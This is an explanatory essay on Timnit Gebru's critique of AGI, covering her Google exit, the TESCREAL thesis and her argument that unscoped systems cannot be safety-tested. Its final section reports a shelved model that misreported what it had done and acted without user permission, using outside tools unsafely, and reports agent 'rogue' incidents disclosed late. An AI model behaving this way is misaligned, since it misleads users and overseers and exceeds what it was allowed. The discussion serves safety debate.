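# Timnit Gebru's critique of AGI and the "TESCREAL" ideologies

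## Who is Timnit Gebru, and what changed in her position after Google?

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who studies the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) does to people with little say in how companies build it. Google hired her in 2018, and she co-led its Ethical AI team until December 2020. A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), an independent research group. Since 2022 she has been one of the best-known opponents of efforts to build artificial general intelligence. She and the philosopher Émile P. Torres trace those efforts to seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They named the group TESCREAL, after the ideologies' initials, and link it to eugenics.

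Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that would match or exceed people at most mental tasks, though researchers have never agreed on a definition. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some researchers count AGI among these risks because people might fail to control a system more capable than they are. This is the main concern of AI safety, a research community that works on controlling advanced systems. AI ethics, the community Gebru comes from, works mostly on harms that already occur, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the treatment of the workers who prepare data. The two communities overlap, and people use both names loosely.

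Gebru, the child of Eritrean parents, grew up in Addis Ababa and fled as a teenager when war broke out between Ethiopia and Eritrea. For much of her life, she said in the Associated Press' *Ex-Google AI skeptic Timnit Gebru starts anew* (2022), she chose subjects because she liked them and saw no link between engineering and wars or labour. She designed audio circuits at Apple before taking a doctorate in computer vision at Stanford. Two events pushed her towards ethics, according to TIME's *Why Timnit Gebru Isn’t Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI's Problems* (2022). The first came when she called the police after someone assaulted her friend, a Black woman, in a bar, and the officers handcuffed the friend. The second was a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that software American courts used to predict reoffending wrongly rated Black defendants "high risk" more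 often than white ones.

Her research dealt with systems already in use. In *Gender Shades* (2018), she and Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab tested commercial face-analysis products, which got the sex of dark-skinned women wrong up to 35% of the time but made almost no errors on white men. She also proposed that every dataset carry a datasheet recording what it contains and what uses it suits. She told The Markup that the idea came from her work as a circuit designer, where components come with such documents. Her survey chapter *Race and Gender* uses similar examples: surveillance by face recognition, the prediction of reoffending, and automated diagnosis.

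### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

The paper that led to her departure from Google was about large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next. Colleagues had begun asking her about the ethics of these models, and in 2020 she wrote the paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?", with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and several others. Companies were then competing to build the largest model.

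"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that training a very large model takes so much money and electricity that only rich organisations can do it, while the environmental damage falls largely on people who get little from the product. It also denies that gathering more of the web brings in more points of view, because the people who write most online are unrepresentative and a model trained on their text picks up their prejudices. Past a certain size, it adds, nobody can document what the dataset holds. Gebru still argues this way. In Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) she said that the internet "represents hegemonic views" and that even Wikipedia is "overwhelmingly Western and male".

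"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" compares a language model to a parrot because, it argues, the model strings words together according to their probabilities (hence "stochastic") without any reference to meaning. Readers supply the meaning themselves, because they are used to fluent text coming from people who mean something by it. They can therefore mistake false or bigoted output for considered speech, and anyone who wants to spread disinformation can easily produce it with a model. The paper urges developers to weigh such risks before building a model, and to choose and document their data with care.

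The abilities of later models have made the strong form of the paper's claim about meaning much harder to defend, but its points about cost and data do not depend on that claim. Gebru's complaint in 2020 was about the haste of development and the size of the models. She told the Associated Press that she and her co-authors wanted to warn people against a "rush". The paper's argument did not depend on AGI or extinction.

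### Fired or resigned

In December 2020, Gebru told MIT Technology Review that Megan Kacholia, a Google vice-president, had ordered her and her co-authors on the Thursday before Thanksgiving to retract the paper by 27 November. Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page reply to the objections, as far as she could gather them. The following Monday, Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had either withdrawn the paper or taken the names off it. Gebru answered with a list of conditions. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women and their allies, urging colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nothing came of them. On 2 December, Google cut off her account.

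Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed Gebru's email and the one Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, sent to staff afterwards. Dean wrote that Gebru had resigned. By his account, she made several demands, including the identity of everyone consulted in the review of the paper, and said that if Google didn't meet them she would leave and work on an end date, which Google accepted. Dean also said that Gebru and her co-authors had shared the paper a day before its deadline, when Google required two weeks, and that they had ignored research on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias.

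Gebru says Google fired her. "I was fired by @JeffDean for my email to Brain women and Allies," she wrote on Twitter, in a post that the Columbia Journalism Review quoted. She says that she alerted the company's public relations and policy staff before she started writing the paper, sent the draft to more than thirty researchers, and cited 128 works. She also says nobody would tell her who had raised the objections to it.

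Gebru says Google fired her and Google says she resigned, but both accounts include her conditional offer to leave. She told Bloomberg, as Fortune (2020) relayed, that she had said she would resign after a transition period if Google refused to address her concerns. She and Google disagree about whether that offer counted as an immediate resignation. Her description seems to fit the events better, because Google chose the date and justified the haste by calling her email to colleagues "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager", which is a reason for dismissing someone. The two sides also disagree about whether the paper followed the review rules, and the record contains only their conflicting accounts. NDTV reported that Dean later told employees he was sorry for how he had handled her exit, which is not an admission that the company fired her.

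By mid-December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed a petition against what they called "unprecedented research censorship". Gebru doubts that the paper would have attracted much attention without the dismissal.

She opened DAIR on 2 December 2021, the first anniversary of her departure. She expected most large technology companies to blacklist her, and she no longer wanted to work in one. Just after her dismissal, she had still thought that ethics researchers might do useful work inside companies if the law protected them and regulators watched their employers. By 2022 she was saying that she could not spend all her time "trying to reform other people". "Distributed" in the institute's name means that researchers stay in the places they study. For example, Raesetje Sefala, who grew up in a township, was the research fellow on an early project that studied the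 traces of apartheid in satellite images of South Africa.

### What she thought before

Her doubts about talk of AI catastrophe predate her time at Google. The best evidence is an unpublished article she wrote shortly after a conference in 2015. In it, she wrote that she worried about the future of AI because of the "homogeneous, one-dimensional group of men" who were advancing the technology, and "Not because of the risk of rogue machines taking over." TIME printed these lines in January 2022, ten months before she attacked effective altruism in print, so her later argument is unlikely to have influenced them.

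Everything else about this period comes from Gebru's memory, years afterwards. In 2015, Elon Musk was already warning that AI could destroy humanity. Gebru told the journalist Gil Duran that she asked Musk that year why he worried so much about AI, and whether climate change wasn't the existential risk (Duran, 2026, *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*). Musk replied that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. If she remembers the exchange correctly, they disagreed partly over a definition. Musk counted only extinction, while she seems to have had in mind a wider class of disaster, one already under way.

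She also says she disliked effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, when few people had heard of it. In a 2023 public conversation with Torres, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she recalled that more than ten years earlier someone had described to her the idea of using data to give money away as efficiently as possible. It "rubbed me the wrong way", she said, because it was based on an abstraction rather than a connection with the people around her. Later an acquaintance came back from an effective altruism conference, where the investor Peter Thiel had given the keynote, and told her that working on AI was the most important thing anyone could do. The acquaintance argued that so many people might live in the future that preventing a superintelligent machine from wiping out humanity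 would outweigh everything else, even if the chance of that happening were tiny. Gebru thought this argument was ridiculous.

When Musk and others announced OpenAI in 2015, with the stated purpose of making AGI safe and beneficial, Gebru was angry enough to write a letter to herself about it. She remembers objecting to a "really homogeneous group of people" casting themselves as saviours. The unpublished article uses similar wording, which gives her recollection some support.

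She published none of this at the time because, she says, she had no need to. The people who talked about superintelligence were on the fringe of AI, many in the field laughed at Musk, and a researcher could work without taking their money or meeting them often.

### What changed

The first sign of a broader position comes from DAIR's early days. In a talk about her plans for the institute, reported by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Gebru objected to the "push for generality in machine learning". "I'm totally against that," she said, arguing that researchers had to work "context by context, community by community". This is an engineer's and an organiser's reason for opposing AGI, unrelated to eugenics, and someone could accept it while rejecting everything she has since said about ideology.

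Gebru's ideological argument reached a wide public in November 2022, when Wired published her article *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*. She blamed effective altruism for shaping the AI research agenda and setting off a race to build harmful systems. In talks during 2023 she extended this criticism to the whole project of building AGI, and in 2024 she and Torres published the paper that sets out the TESCREAL thesis in full.

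In the Truthdig conversation, she gave two reasons for the change. One was the money and influence of the people she used to avoid. They were now "at the forefront of all of the funding", and she felt they were preventing her from doing her job. Her main example was Anthropic, an AI company whose founders had left OpenAI. It had received hundreds of millions of dollars from donors and investors close to effective altruism, above all the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. She is right that companies set up to pursue advanced general AI moved from the margin of the field to its centre within about a decade. But by her own account, Google also bought DeepMind, the London laboratory founded to build AGI, and Microsoft more or less bought OpenAI, so ordinary commercial money accounted for much of that shift.

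Gebru's position also changed because of what she learned while writing with Torres, a former longtermist who knew the literature. She had approached Torres with the idea of a paper on eugenic thinking in the AGI movement, so she already suspected a connection, but she had supposed it was a "roundabout kind of subtle thing". She concluded that it was direct after reading Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who co-edited an early book on AGI in 2007 and has also written a manifesto for cosmism, a movement that looks forward to humanity merging with technology and spreading through space. As she understood him, Goertzel wanted AGI in order to create beings that would no longer be human, which she found "very sad". She said that he had not been influential in her part of the field and that she had never had to read him before.

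Gebru left Google nearly two years before the Wired essay. When she explains why she took up the subject, she cites who had come to fund AI and what she read, and does not mention her dismissal. Losing the job gave her the independence to make such criticisms, and probably a harsher view of the companies, but her own account does not support the idea that it turned her from a moderate critic into a radical one.

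There is little sign that Gebru ever changed her mind about the risk of extinction from AI, though if anything her tone has hardened. In 2015 she said that rogue machines were not her reason for concern, which is compatible with thinking them possible. She has since treated the idea as a fiction that serves the people who spread it. In 2023 she told the Truthdig audience not to "buy into this super intelligence hype", and in November 2026 she complained to Duran of having to tell the press that "magical machine gods don't exist". The larger change is in what would satisfy her. A more varied profession, smaller models and better-documented data would have met much of her criticism in 2015 and 2020. Since 2022 no such reform could, because she now objects to the goal of building AGI.

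Her standing outside the industry has since grown. She was among the winners of the 2026 Right Livelihood Award, a Swedish prize for work towards a more just and peaceful world. The citation commends her "for challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" and for technology "rooted in justice, lived experience and human agency" (ABC News, *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI*, 2026). Right Livelihood scheduled the ceremony for 1 December in Stockholm (*2026 Award Presentation*, 2026).

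Gebru has written a fuller account of these years in *Deep Unlearning: The Rise of AI and the Radicalization of a Tech Idealist*, which is part memoir and part manifesto. She has been giving interviews about the book since the summer of 2026. Simon & Schuster is due to publish it in the United States on 16 February 2027, and Verso in Britain on 2 March.

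## What is the TESCREAL thesis, and does its link to eugenics hold?

Gebru and Torres set out the thesis in "The TESCREAL Bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence", published in First Monday in April 2024. They argue that engineers cannot properly test a system with no defined use, and they ask why so many people in AI still treat building one as an obvious goal. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society republished, they answer that the values behind the goal are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". They add that many of the old prejudices came with those values.

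The acronym began as shorthand. In the Truthdig conversation, Torres explained that the draft kept stalling on lists of the same people's affiliations. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expected the singularity, knew Goertzel well, had close ties to Rationalists and effective altruists, and helped to found longtermism. The seven ideologies, roughly in order of appearance, are these:

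- Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to enhance themselves radically, for instance by living indefinitely or becoming far more intelligent, until they are "posthuman".
- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement. Its members, who gathered around Max More's Extropy Institute in the 1990s, wanted intelligence and lifespan to grow without limit and trusted free markets more than governments.
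- Singularitarianism is the expectation that AI able to improve itself will overtake human intelligence, at a moment called the singularity, together with the wish to help bring that about.
- Cosmism, in the modern form that Goertzel promotes, goes beyond settling space and hopes eventually to re-engineer the universe. An older Russian movement has the same name.
- Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, a web forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members try to reason better, and many concluded that AI was among the most important things to reason about.
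- Effective altruism, the target of Gebru's Wired essay, began with global poverty, and part of the movement later turned to AI.
- Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics, largely because so many people might live then. Bostrom has put the number of digital people the reachable universe could hold at 10⁵⁸, or one followed by 58 zeros.

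### From Galton to AGI

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, Jaiswal (2025) explains that they divide eugenics into two waves. First-wave eugenics began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. Its followers tried to improve the "human stock" by encouraging people with desirable traits to have children and preventing the "unfit" from having any, which would take many generations. Second-wave eugenics came after genetic engineering made it conceivable to improve people within a single generation.

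The biologist Julian Huxley connects transhumanism to eugenics. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, writing that the human species could "transcend itself", and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, according to Globaia, which has published an annotated guide to the paper. Torres describes the step from eugenics to transhumanism as natural, because anyone who thinks breeding or technology can produce the best version of humanity might also want to use them to create a superior species.

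The Extropians turned the idea into a movement. They held their first conference in California in 1994, where the computer scientist Hans Moravec gave a keynote on how robots would inevitably supersede humans, according to *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, a history from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel all took part in the movement. Goertzel popularised the term AGI in 2007 at the suggestion of Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, according to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* He called the successor he hoped to build "transhuman AGI". Gebru traces this lineage through DeepMind, which Musk and Thiel funded early on, to OpenAI and Anthropic.

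Gebru and Torres give four reasons for treating the seven ideologies as one bundle. The ideologies share roots in transhumanism, and many people belong to several of them. Their adherents expect either utopia or apocalypse, depending on AGI. The prejudices of first-wave eugenics, above all a preoccupation with IQ, are "pervasive" among them. They also have extremely wealthy backers. Jaiswal's summary lists Musk, Thiel, Bankman-Fried and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz among the present and former billionaires who have together given tens of billions of dollars.

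Gebru and Torres conclude from this that the TESCREAL ideologies drive the race to build AGI. But they add that not everyone who works towards AGI holds these views, and that many don't know how close they are to them. A survey showing that most OpenAI engineers had never heard of cosmism would therefore not refute the thesis, which is about the people who set and funded the goal of building AGI.

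### One worldview or several?

The bundle includes people who detest one another's politics. Yudkowsky, the best-known "doomer", thinks that AGI built with present knowledge would kill everyone, and wants research stopped indefinitely. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, an "accelerationist", thinks that those who delay AI will be responsible for the deaths of people it could have saved. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres said that "family disputes can be vicious". Torres says that the two camps want much the same future, in which humanity's descendants become digital and colonise space, and differ mainly on how likely AGI is to kill everyone first.

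Ozy Brennan, a member of the rationalist community and one of Torres's sharpest critics, grants much of this. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024), Brennan lists what Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume: that human minds are not special, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI is among the most important technologies, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in voting and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant. Brennan thinks the label is useful for an outsider trying to follow arguments in Silicon Valley.

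Brennan denies that these premises amount to a creed. An effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or wanting to settle space, and Torres, in Brennan's view, writes as though anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs holds them all. Torres replies that they have never called everyone who identifies with one of the letters a "TESCREAList". Brennan has since become more doubtful even about the common ground, telling Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to change the world roughly as the internet did, while many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make them immortal. If that is right, Andreessen doesn't share the premise about a very strange future, and Brennan conceded too much in 2024. But Torres (2023) reported in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that Andreessen had once called himself a "TESCREAList" on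 his Twitter profile, though he may have been joking.

In 2023 Eli Sennesh and James Hughes called the thesis a conspiracy theory that groups incompatible views together. The conspiracy charge seems wrong, because Gebru and Torres allege no secret plan and the ties they describe (shared offices, conferences and donors) are mostly public. The incompatibility charge is stronger. Extropians thought the state slowed progress, whereas many effective altruists want governments to regulate AI, and Hughes has long argued for a transhumanism of the democratic left. "TESCREAL" may describe a shared picture of the future, but it is a poor guide to what people in the bundle want governments to do.

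As Brennan says in a note, much of Brennan's essay concerns views that Torres holds alone, such as the call to slow or halt technological innovation. Torres alone also makes the charge of "pro-extinctionism", which is that posthumans will replace our species if AI companies succeed on their own terms. Brennan answers that Yudkowsky is "profoundly anti-death". They disagree partly about personal identity, since Brennan would count an upload with the same memories and personality as the same person, and Torres would not. Gebru and Torres's historical argument does not depend on resolving this dispute.

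### Descent from eugenics

The historical link to eugenics is strongest for transhumanism itself. Julian Huxley is documented as both a eugenicist and an advocate of transhumanism, and modern transhumanists adopted his term and much of his ambition.

It is less clear that what they took over is still eugenics. Wilson, in *Eugenic Thinking and the Cognitive Sciences*, defines eugenic thinking as sorting people by the desirable or undesirable traits they are likely to transmit to future generations. Choosing embryos for intelligence comes close to this. Uploading a mind or building a machine transmits no traits to children, and neither requires ranking people. Torres uses a broader notion, "liberal eugenics", in which individuals choose enhancement for themselves, and argues that such a programme would restrict freedom in practice. That is a reasonable worry about genetic enhancement, but it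 applies to AGI only if wanting a superior machine resembles wanting superior children, and the resemblance is loose.

The link to eugenics is also weaker for the later ideologies in the acronym. In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru said that the "REAL" half, meaning Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, need not be transhumanist, and that all seven ideologies share a utilitarian habit of maximising something. This weakens her thesis more than she seemed to notice, because the link to eugenics depends on transhumanism. It doesn't extend to an effective altruist who buys mosquito nets and has no interest in posthumans. The shared habit of maximising is a different connection, and utilitarianism is older than Galton's eugenics.

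Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, objects to the history on other grounds. He told Religion News Service that the thesis is "highly polemical" and omits many other strands in the history of AI. He has a point about the omissions. The founders of the field in the 1950s already hoped to build machines that could think, and turned to narrower tasks when progress proved slow, so Goertzel was renaming an existing goal. Gebru has a partial answer. Writers had already found eugenicist undertones in the work of John McCarthy, who helped coin the term "artificial intelligence", and California was a centre of eugenics in the twentieth century. But this would be a second link to eugenics, separate from the one through Huxley and the Extropians, and it would need its own evidence.

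Lazar also blamed the lack of serious scholarly engagement on Gebru and Torres's habit of using social media to attack people who disagree with them. Torres replied that the concept is new and increasingly used, that "polemical" is "in the eye of the beholder", and that a movement so powerful and "often racist" gives good reason to be upset. This reply addresses the tone but not the missing history. Some researchers do use the thesis, but they adopt its genealogy without testing it. *Whose Safety?* (2026), for example, draws on it to argue that the humanity AI safety promises to save leaves out Black people.

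Even if the whole genealogy were right, it would not by itself count against AGI, because judging an idea by its origin alone is the genetic fallacy. Galton also devised the statistical methods of correlation and regression, partly to study heredity, and statisticians still use them. Gebru and Torres mostly avoid the fallacy, because they use the history to explain why people want AGI and rest their moral case on present prejudice and harm. Their readers are more at risk of committing it. The word "eugenics" brings forced sterilisation to mind, and readers can easily extend that condemnation to people who want voluntary enhancement, or safer software, before anyone has shown that they deserve it.

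*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) distinguishes the general concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it. People who all value justice can similarly disagree about what it requires. The ideas that critics attack under the TESCREAL label belong to one conception of AI safety, which includes a specific view of AGI's place in human history. Someone could reject that view entirely and still want research into keeping AI systems under control.

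### Attitudes today

If descent alone proves little, the moral criticism depends mainly on the claim that the prejudices of first-wave eugenicists persist. Gebru and Torres cite messages from 1996 in which leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence. They also point out that leading figures in the movement approvingly cite Charles Murray, known for his claims about race and IQ. In an influential 2002 paper, Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the worry that less intelligent people are having more children, among the existential risks. He did not think the danger serious, since IQ scores had been rising and parents would soon be able to choose genetic enhancements for their children. But such enhancement is what Gebru and Torres mean by second-wave eugenics, so the passage supports their reading fairly well.

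The most telling evidence comes from Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, who reported that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested a scheme for scoring people's expected value to the long-term future. Candidates would lose points for an IQ of 100 and could gain them only for an IQ above 120. According to Gebru and Torres, the scheme gave low scores to people working on poverty or climate change and the highest scores to those working on AI. Much of the "obsession with IQ" that the paper describes could be innocent, since people can care about intelligence without thinking less of those who have less of it. Deducting points for average intelligence is harder to excuse, although the scheme was a trial.

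Such examples don't show how common these attitudes are in a community of many thousands, because critics who look for offensive statements will find them in any large group that writes at length online. Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* complains that the label attributes the worst traits of anyone in the bundle to everyone in it. Gebru and Torres call the attitudes "pervasive" but don't count how often they occur. To support that claim, they would need something like a survey of attitudes among effective altruists or transhumanists, with a comparison group of similar age, class and education.

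Still, leaders' statements count for more than those of members picked at random, because leaders choose what to fund and whom to hire. Their statements also show what a community will tolerate. The evidence here is mixed. When a racist message that Bostrom had sent to the Extropian list came to light in January 2023, he apologised and the Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words, yet he kept his standing as a founding thinker of longtermism. A decade earlier, writing from inside the movement, Abbott (2013) had urged transhumanists in *The Specter of Eugenics* to reject biological determinism and work for social justice.

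Gebru and Torres have shown that some prominent people in these circles held or excused eugenicist views about intelligence, but they have not shown that most members do. Some arguments linking AI to eugenics don't need that claim. Quinn's *Disabling Intelligences* (2026) discusses a book of the same name, which argues that AI systems act as engines of discrimination. That argument depends on what the systems do to people, not on what their builders believe.

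### Do the ideologies drive the race?

The causal claim is the most ambitious of the three. The same worldview can lead doomers to demand a ban on AGI and accelerationists to demand full speed, so it cannot by itself explain why companies are racing to build AGI.

Gebru argues that fear of AGI has repeatedly led people to build it. As she tells it, Musk panicked when Google bought DeepMind, and helped found OpenAI so that someone else would build AGI safely. When OpenAI came to seem not careful enough, some of its staff left and founded Anthropic. In 2023 Musk signed a public letter calling for a pause and, she says, announced his own company, xAI, the next day. Her dates are wrong, since he announced xAI in July, but he had already incorporated it earlier in the month he signed the letter. The mechanism she describes is real, and it explains how people who feared AGI hastened its development.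 It doesn't apply to Yudkowsky, who now wants nobody to build AGI. Yet Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has credited Yudkowsky with having "got many of us interested in AGI" and called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. That is probably the best piece of evidence for the causal claim, because it comes from someone who made the decision.

Brennan suggests a simpler explanation for much of the behaviour. Someone who believes that AI might kill everyone within thirty years has enough reason to work on it without appealing to longtermism or posthumans. On this account, Torres and the longtermists disagree about how great the danger is, and their philosophical differences hardly matter. Gebru could reply that people came to believe in the danger through these communities. That seems likely for some founders, but it makes the communities important more as a source of beliefs about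 technology than as heirs of eugenics.

Torres (2026), in *The Media Is Failing Us*, argues that the AI companies were founded to realise a utopian vision, that every major company in the race emerged directly from the TESCREAL movement, and that profit became a significant motive only after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The companies' early history gives this some support, since DeepMind and OpenAI set out to build AGI years before anyone could sell it, and OpenAI began as a non-profit. But "every major company" is too strong. Google began as a search company, and by Gebru's own account the deep learning researchers whose methods made the race possible, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, came from outside the bundle. An early start also doesn't show whether the founders were driven by ideology or scientific ambition, since someone who simply wanted to solve the hardest problem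 in computer science would also have started early and without a product.

In explaining the movement's success, Gebru called it a "secular religion" that suits corporations and billionaires, because under it the rich are supposed to save humanity but need not give up their wealth or treat their workers better. If she is right, the ideas spread partly because people with money liked them, so wealth is a cause of the ideology's influence as well as a result of it.

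The motives have become harder to separate now that professing belief in AGI can attract investment. Maréchal (2026) observes in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* that when SpaceX went public in June 2026, its pitch to investors relied heavily on the claim that the industry was close to AGI or superintelligence. An executive who predicts a machine that will solve all of humanity's problems may believe it or may be raising capital, and the prediction alone doesn't show which. Letters and funding decisions from before 2022 are better evidence, because professing such beliefs then brought more ridicule than investment. The choices founders make when acting on their stated beliefs would cost them money are also better evidence. Laboratories with no ties to these communities offer another test. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, also names AGI as its aim.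 If it chose that aim independently, the ideologies were not necessary for the race to build AGI, but if it copied OpenAI, they may have helped start a race that now continues without them.

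## Why does she say AGI cannot be made safe, and what would she build instead?

Gebru also has an engineering case against AGI, separate from her argument about eugenics. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on "defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols". The argument behind this advice has five steps:

1. Engineers can show that a system is safe only by testing it on a stated task, under stated operating conditions.
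2. AGI has neither, because its builders want it to do anything, anywhere.
3. So nobody can properly test AGI for safety.
4. People should not build a system that they cannot properly test for safety.
5. So nobody should build AGI.

Gebru and Torres call such a system "unscoped". Jaiswal notes that they apply the word to products already on sale. Their argument therefore applies to a chatbot that accepts any request, even if no one ever builds AGI.

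In *Frugal AI*, an interview published by the AI Now Institute and two partner organisations, Gebru (2026) made the same point using transport as an example. Nobody tries to design one vehicle that will carry a single person, a hundred people or a helicopter, by land and by sea. ChatGPT can take any input and produce any output, she said, and this way of building AI is "never going to be safe because you don't have a well-defined task".

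### What a fixed task makes possible

Gebru's best-known experiment, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), shows what she has in mind. It tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a photographed face as male or female. The researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which rank high for the share of women in their parliaments. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers classed the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker. They then ran every portrait through each product and calculated the error rates for each group.

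| Product | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A company that quoted only the overall figure could have said its product was right about nine times in ten. The breakdown showed that two of the three products misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women.

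Buolamwini and Gebru also checked whether worse photographs from the African parliaments could explain the gap. They repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where the portraits were as sharp as the European ones and skin types varied widely. The pattern remained, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru could do all this because the task was fixed. Each product assigned one of two labels, so they could mark every answer right or wrong. They could also decide which people a fair test should include, and they knew the conditions their figures applied to. The subjects of official portraits face the camera in good light, so they expected higher error rates on ordinary photographs.

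Most of this has no equivalent for a system that is meant to handle any task. An auditor could check whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write in a regional dialect, but could not use the result to judge the contracts it drafts or the code it writes. To judge the whole system, the auditor would need a list of its uses and some idea of how much each one matters. Nobody has such a list, because users keep finding new uses after release. Many requests also have no agreed right answer, and there is no typical request that could serve as the official portrait did.

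Still, on Gebru's view, a defined task is necessary for safety but not sufficient. All three products in *Gender Shades* had narrow tasks and all three failed; the narrow tasks only made the failures measurable. Gebru also regrets how much of her own specialty, computer vision, is used for surveillance, where a more accurate tool may do more harm.

Her main recent example, OpenAI's Whisper, is weaker. It transcribes and translates speech in many languages, and some doctors use it for their notes. Gebru says that it outputs things nobody said, which older speech recognition did not do. In one case she describes, a remark that a man was wearing a necklace became a statement that he had a knife and had killed people. But transcription is a well-defined task, and anyone with the recording can check the transcript against it. These errors are evidence of a bad design, and of carelessness where,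 as she says, nobody keeps the recording, but they don't show that nobody could have tested Whisper.

### Support from other researchers

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make a related argument in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, which describes six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. The one closest to Gebru's argument is "generality debt", which builds up when researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. They list eight things that "generality" can mean, from handling a variety of tasks to coping with data unlike anything in training, and complain that most papers use the word without specifying which. Here they cite Gebru and Torres, who argue that engineers cannot easily test a system under "standard operating conditions" if its makers advertise it for any environment.

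They also describe an "illusion of consensus" about what AGI is. OpenAI publicly defines AGI in terms of outperforming people at most economically valuable work. But according to press reports they cite, its agreement with Microsoft counted AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A profit target does not specify any system behavior that a safety engineer could test.

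This supports Gebru's argument, though not wholly independently, since one of the sixteen is Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team with her. It also supports a milder conclusion than hers. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the field to pursue many specific goals instead of a single vague one, and to let more people choose them. They don't argue that AGI could never be safe, and they say they "cannot rule out" a version of the goal that avoids the traps. They also discuss a proposal to grade AGI in levels, as engineers grade self-driving cars, with standards for particular risks.

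*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), by some of the same researchers, warns that sceptics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. This matters for the second step of her argument, because an AGI that must cope with "any environment" has no specified operating conditions, while one that must do ordinary office work has quite a few. Her argument therefore works best against the most grandiose definitions of AGI.

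Gebru's allies don't think a better definition would help. On a podcast in December 2025, Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, discussed a new definition of AGI from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and others. Bender said the definition was an attempt to "paper over" the objection that a technology without a defined scope isn't a valid engineering goal. Bender has a point, because a developer can use a definition that lists mental abilities to measure whether a system has them, but not to determine which uses of the system are safe.

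### Can anyone test a general system?

Defenders of general systems can reply that a developer doesn't need to test every use, but can test for particular dangers, such as deceiving users or helping someone make a weapon, and then limit where the system may act. Engineers already treat computers this way. A regulator can certify a medical device without anyone certifying its processor for every program it might run. On this view, whoever deploys a general model sets its scope, and the engineering standard in Gebru's first step applies to each use separately.

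OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve a model called GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence for the reply. Zeff (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without help. But it did worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Both faults can appear in almost any task, so OpenAI could look for them without listing every use of the model. It found them before release and shelved the model, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that general systems cannot be tested at all.

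Those tests showed that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than an earlier model. That is enough to stop a release, but it doesn't show that the earlier model was safe. Such tests sample situations the developer has thought of, and a good result holds only as far as real use resembles the sample.

The record of OpenAI's agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, gives some reason to worry about the rest. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. Most of the incidents it had published by then dated from May or June, before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so they aren't evidence that its newer tests fail, but they show that an agent could cause a serious incident without the developer promptly noticing or disclosing it. This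 matters because limits on deployment work only if someone notices when a system breaks them.

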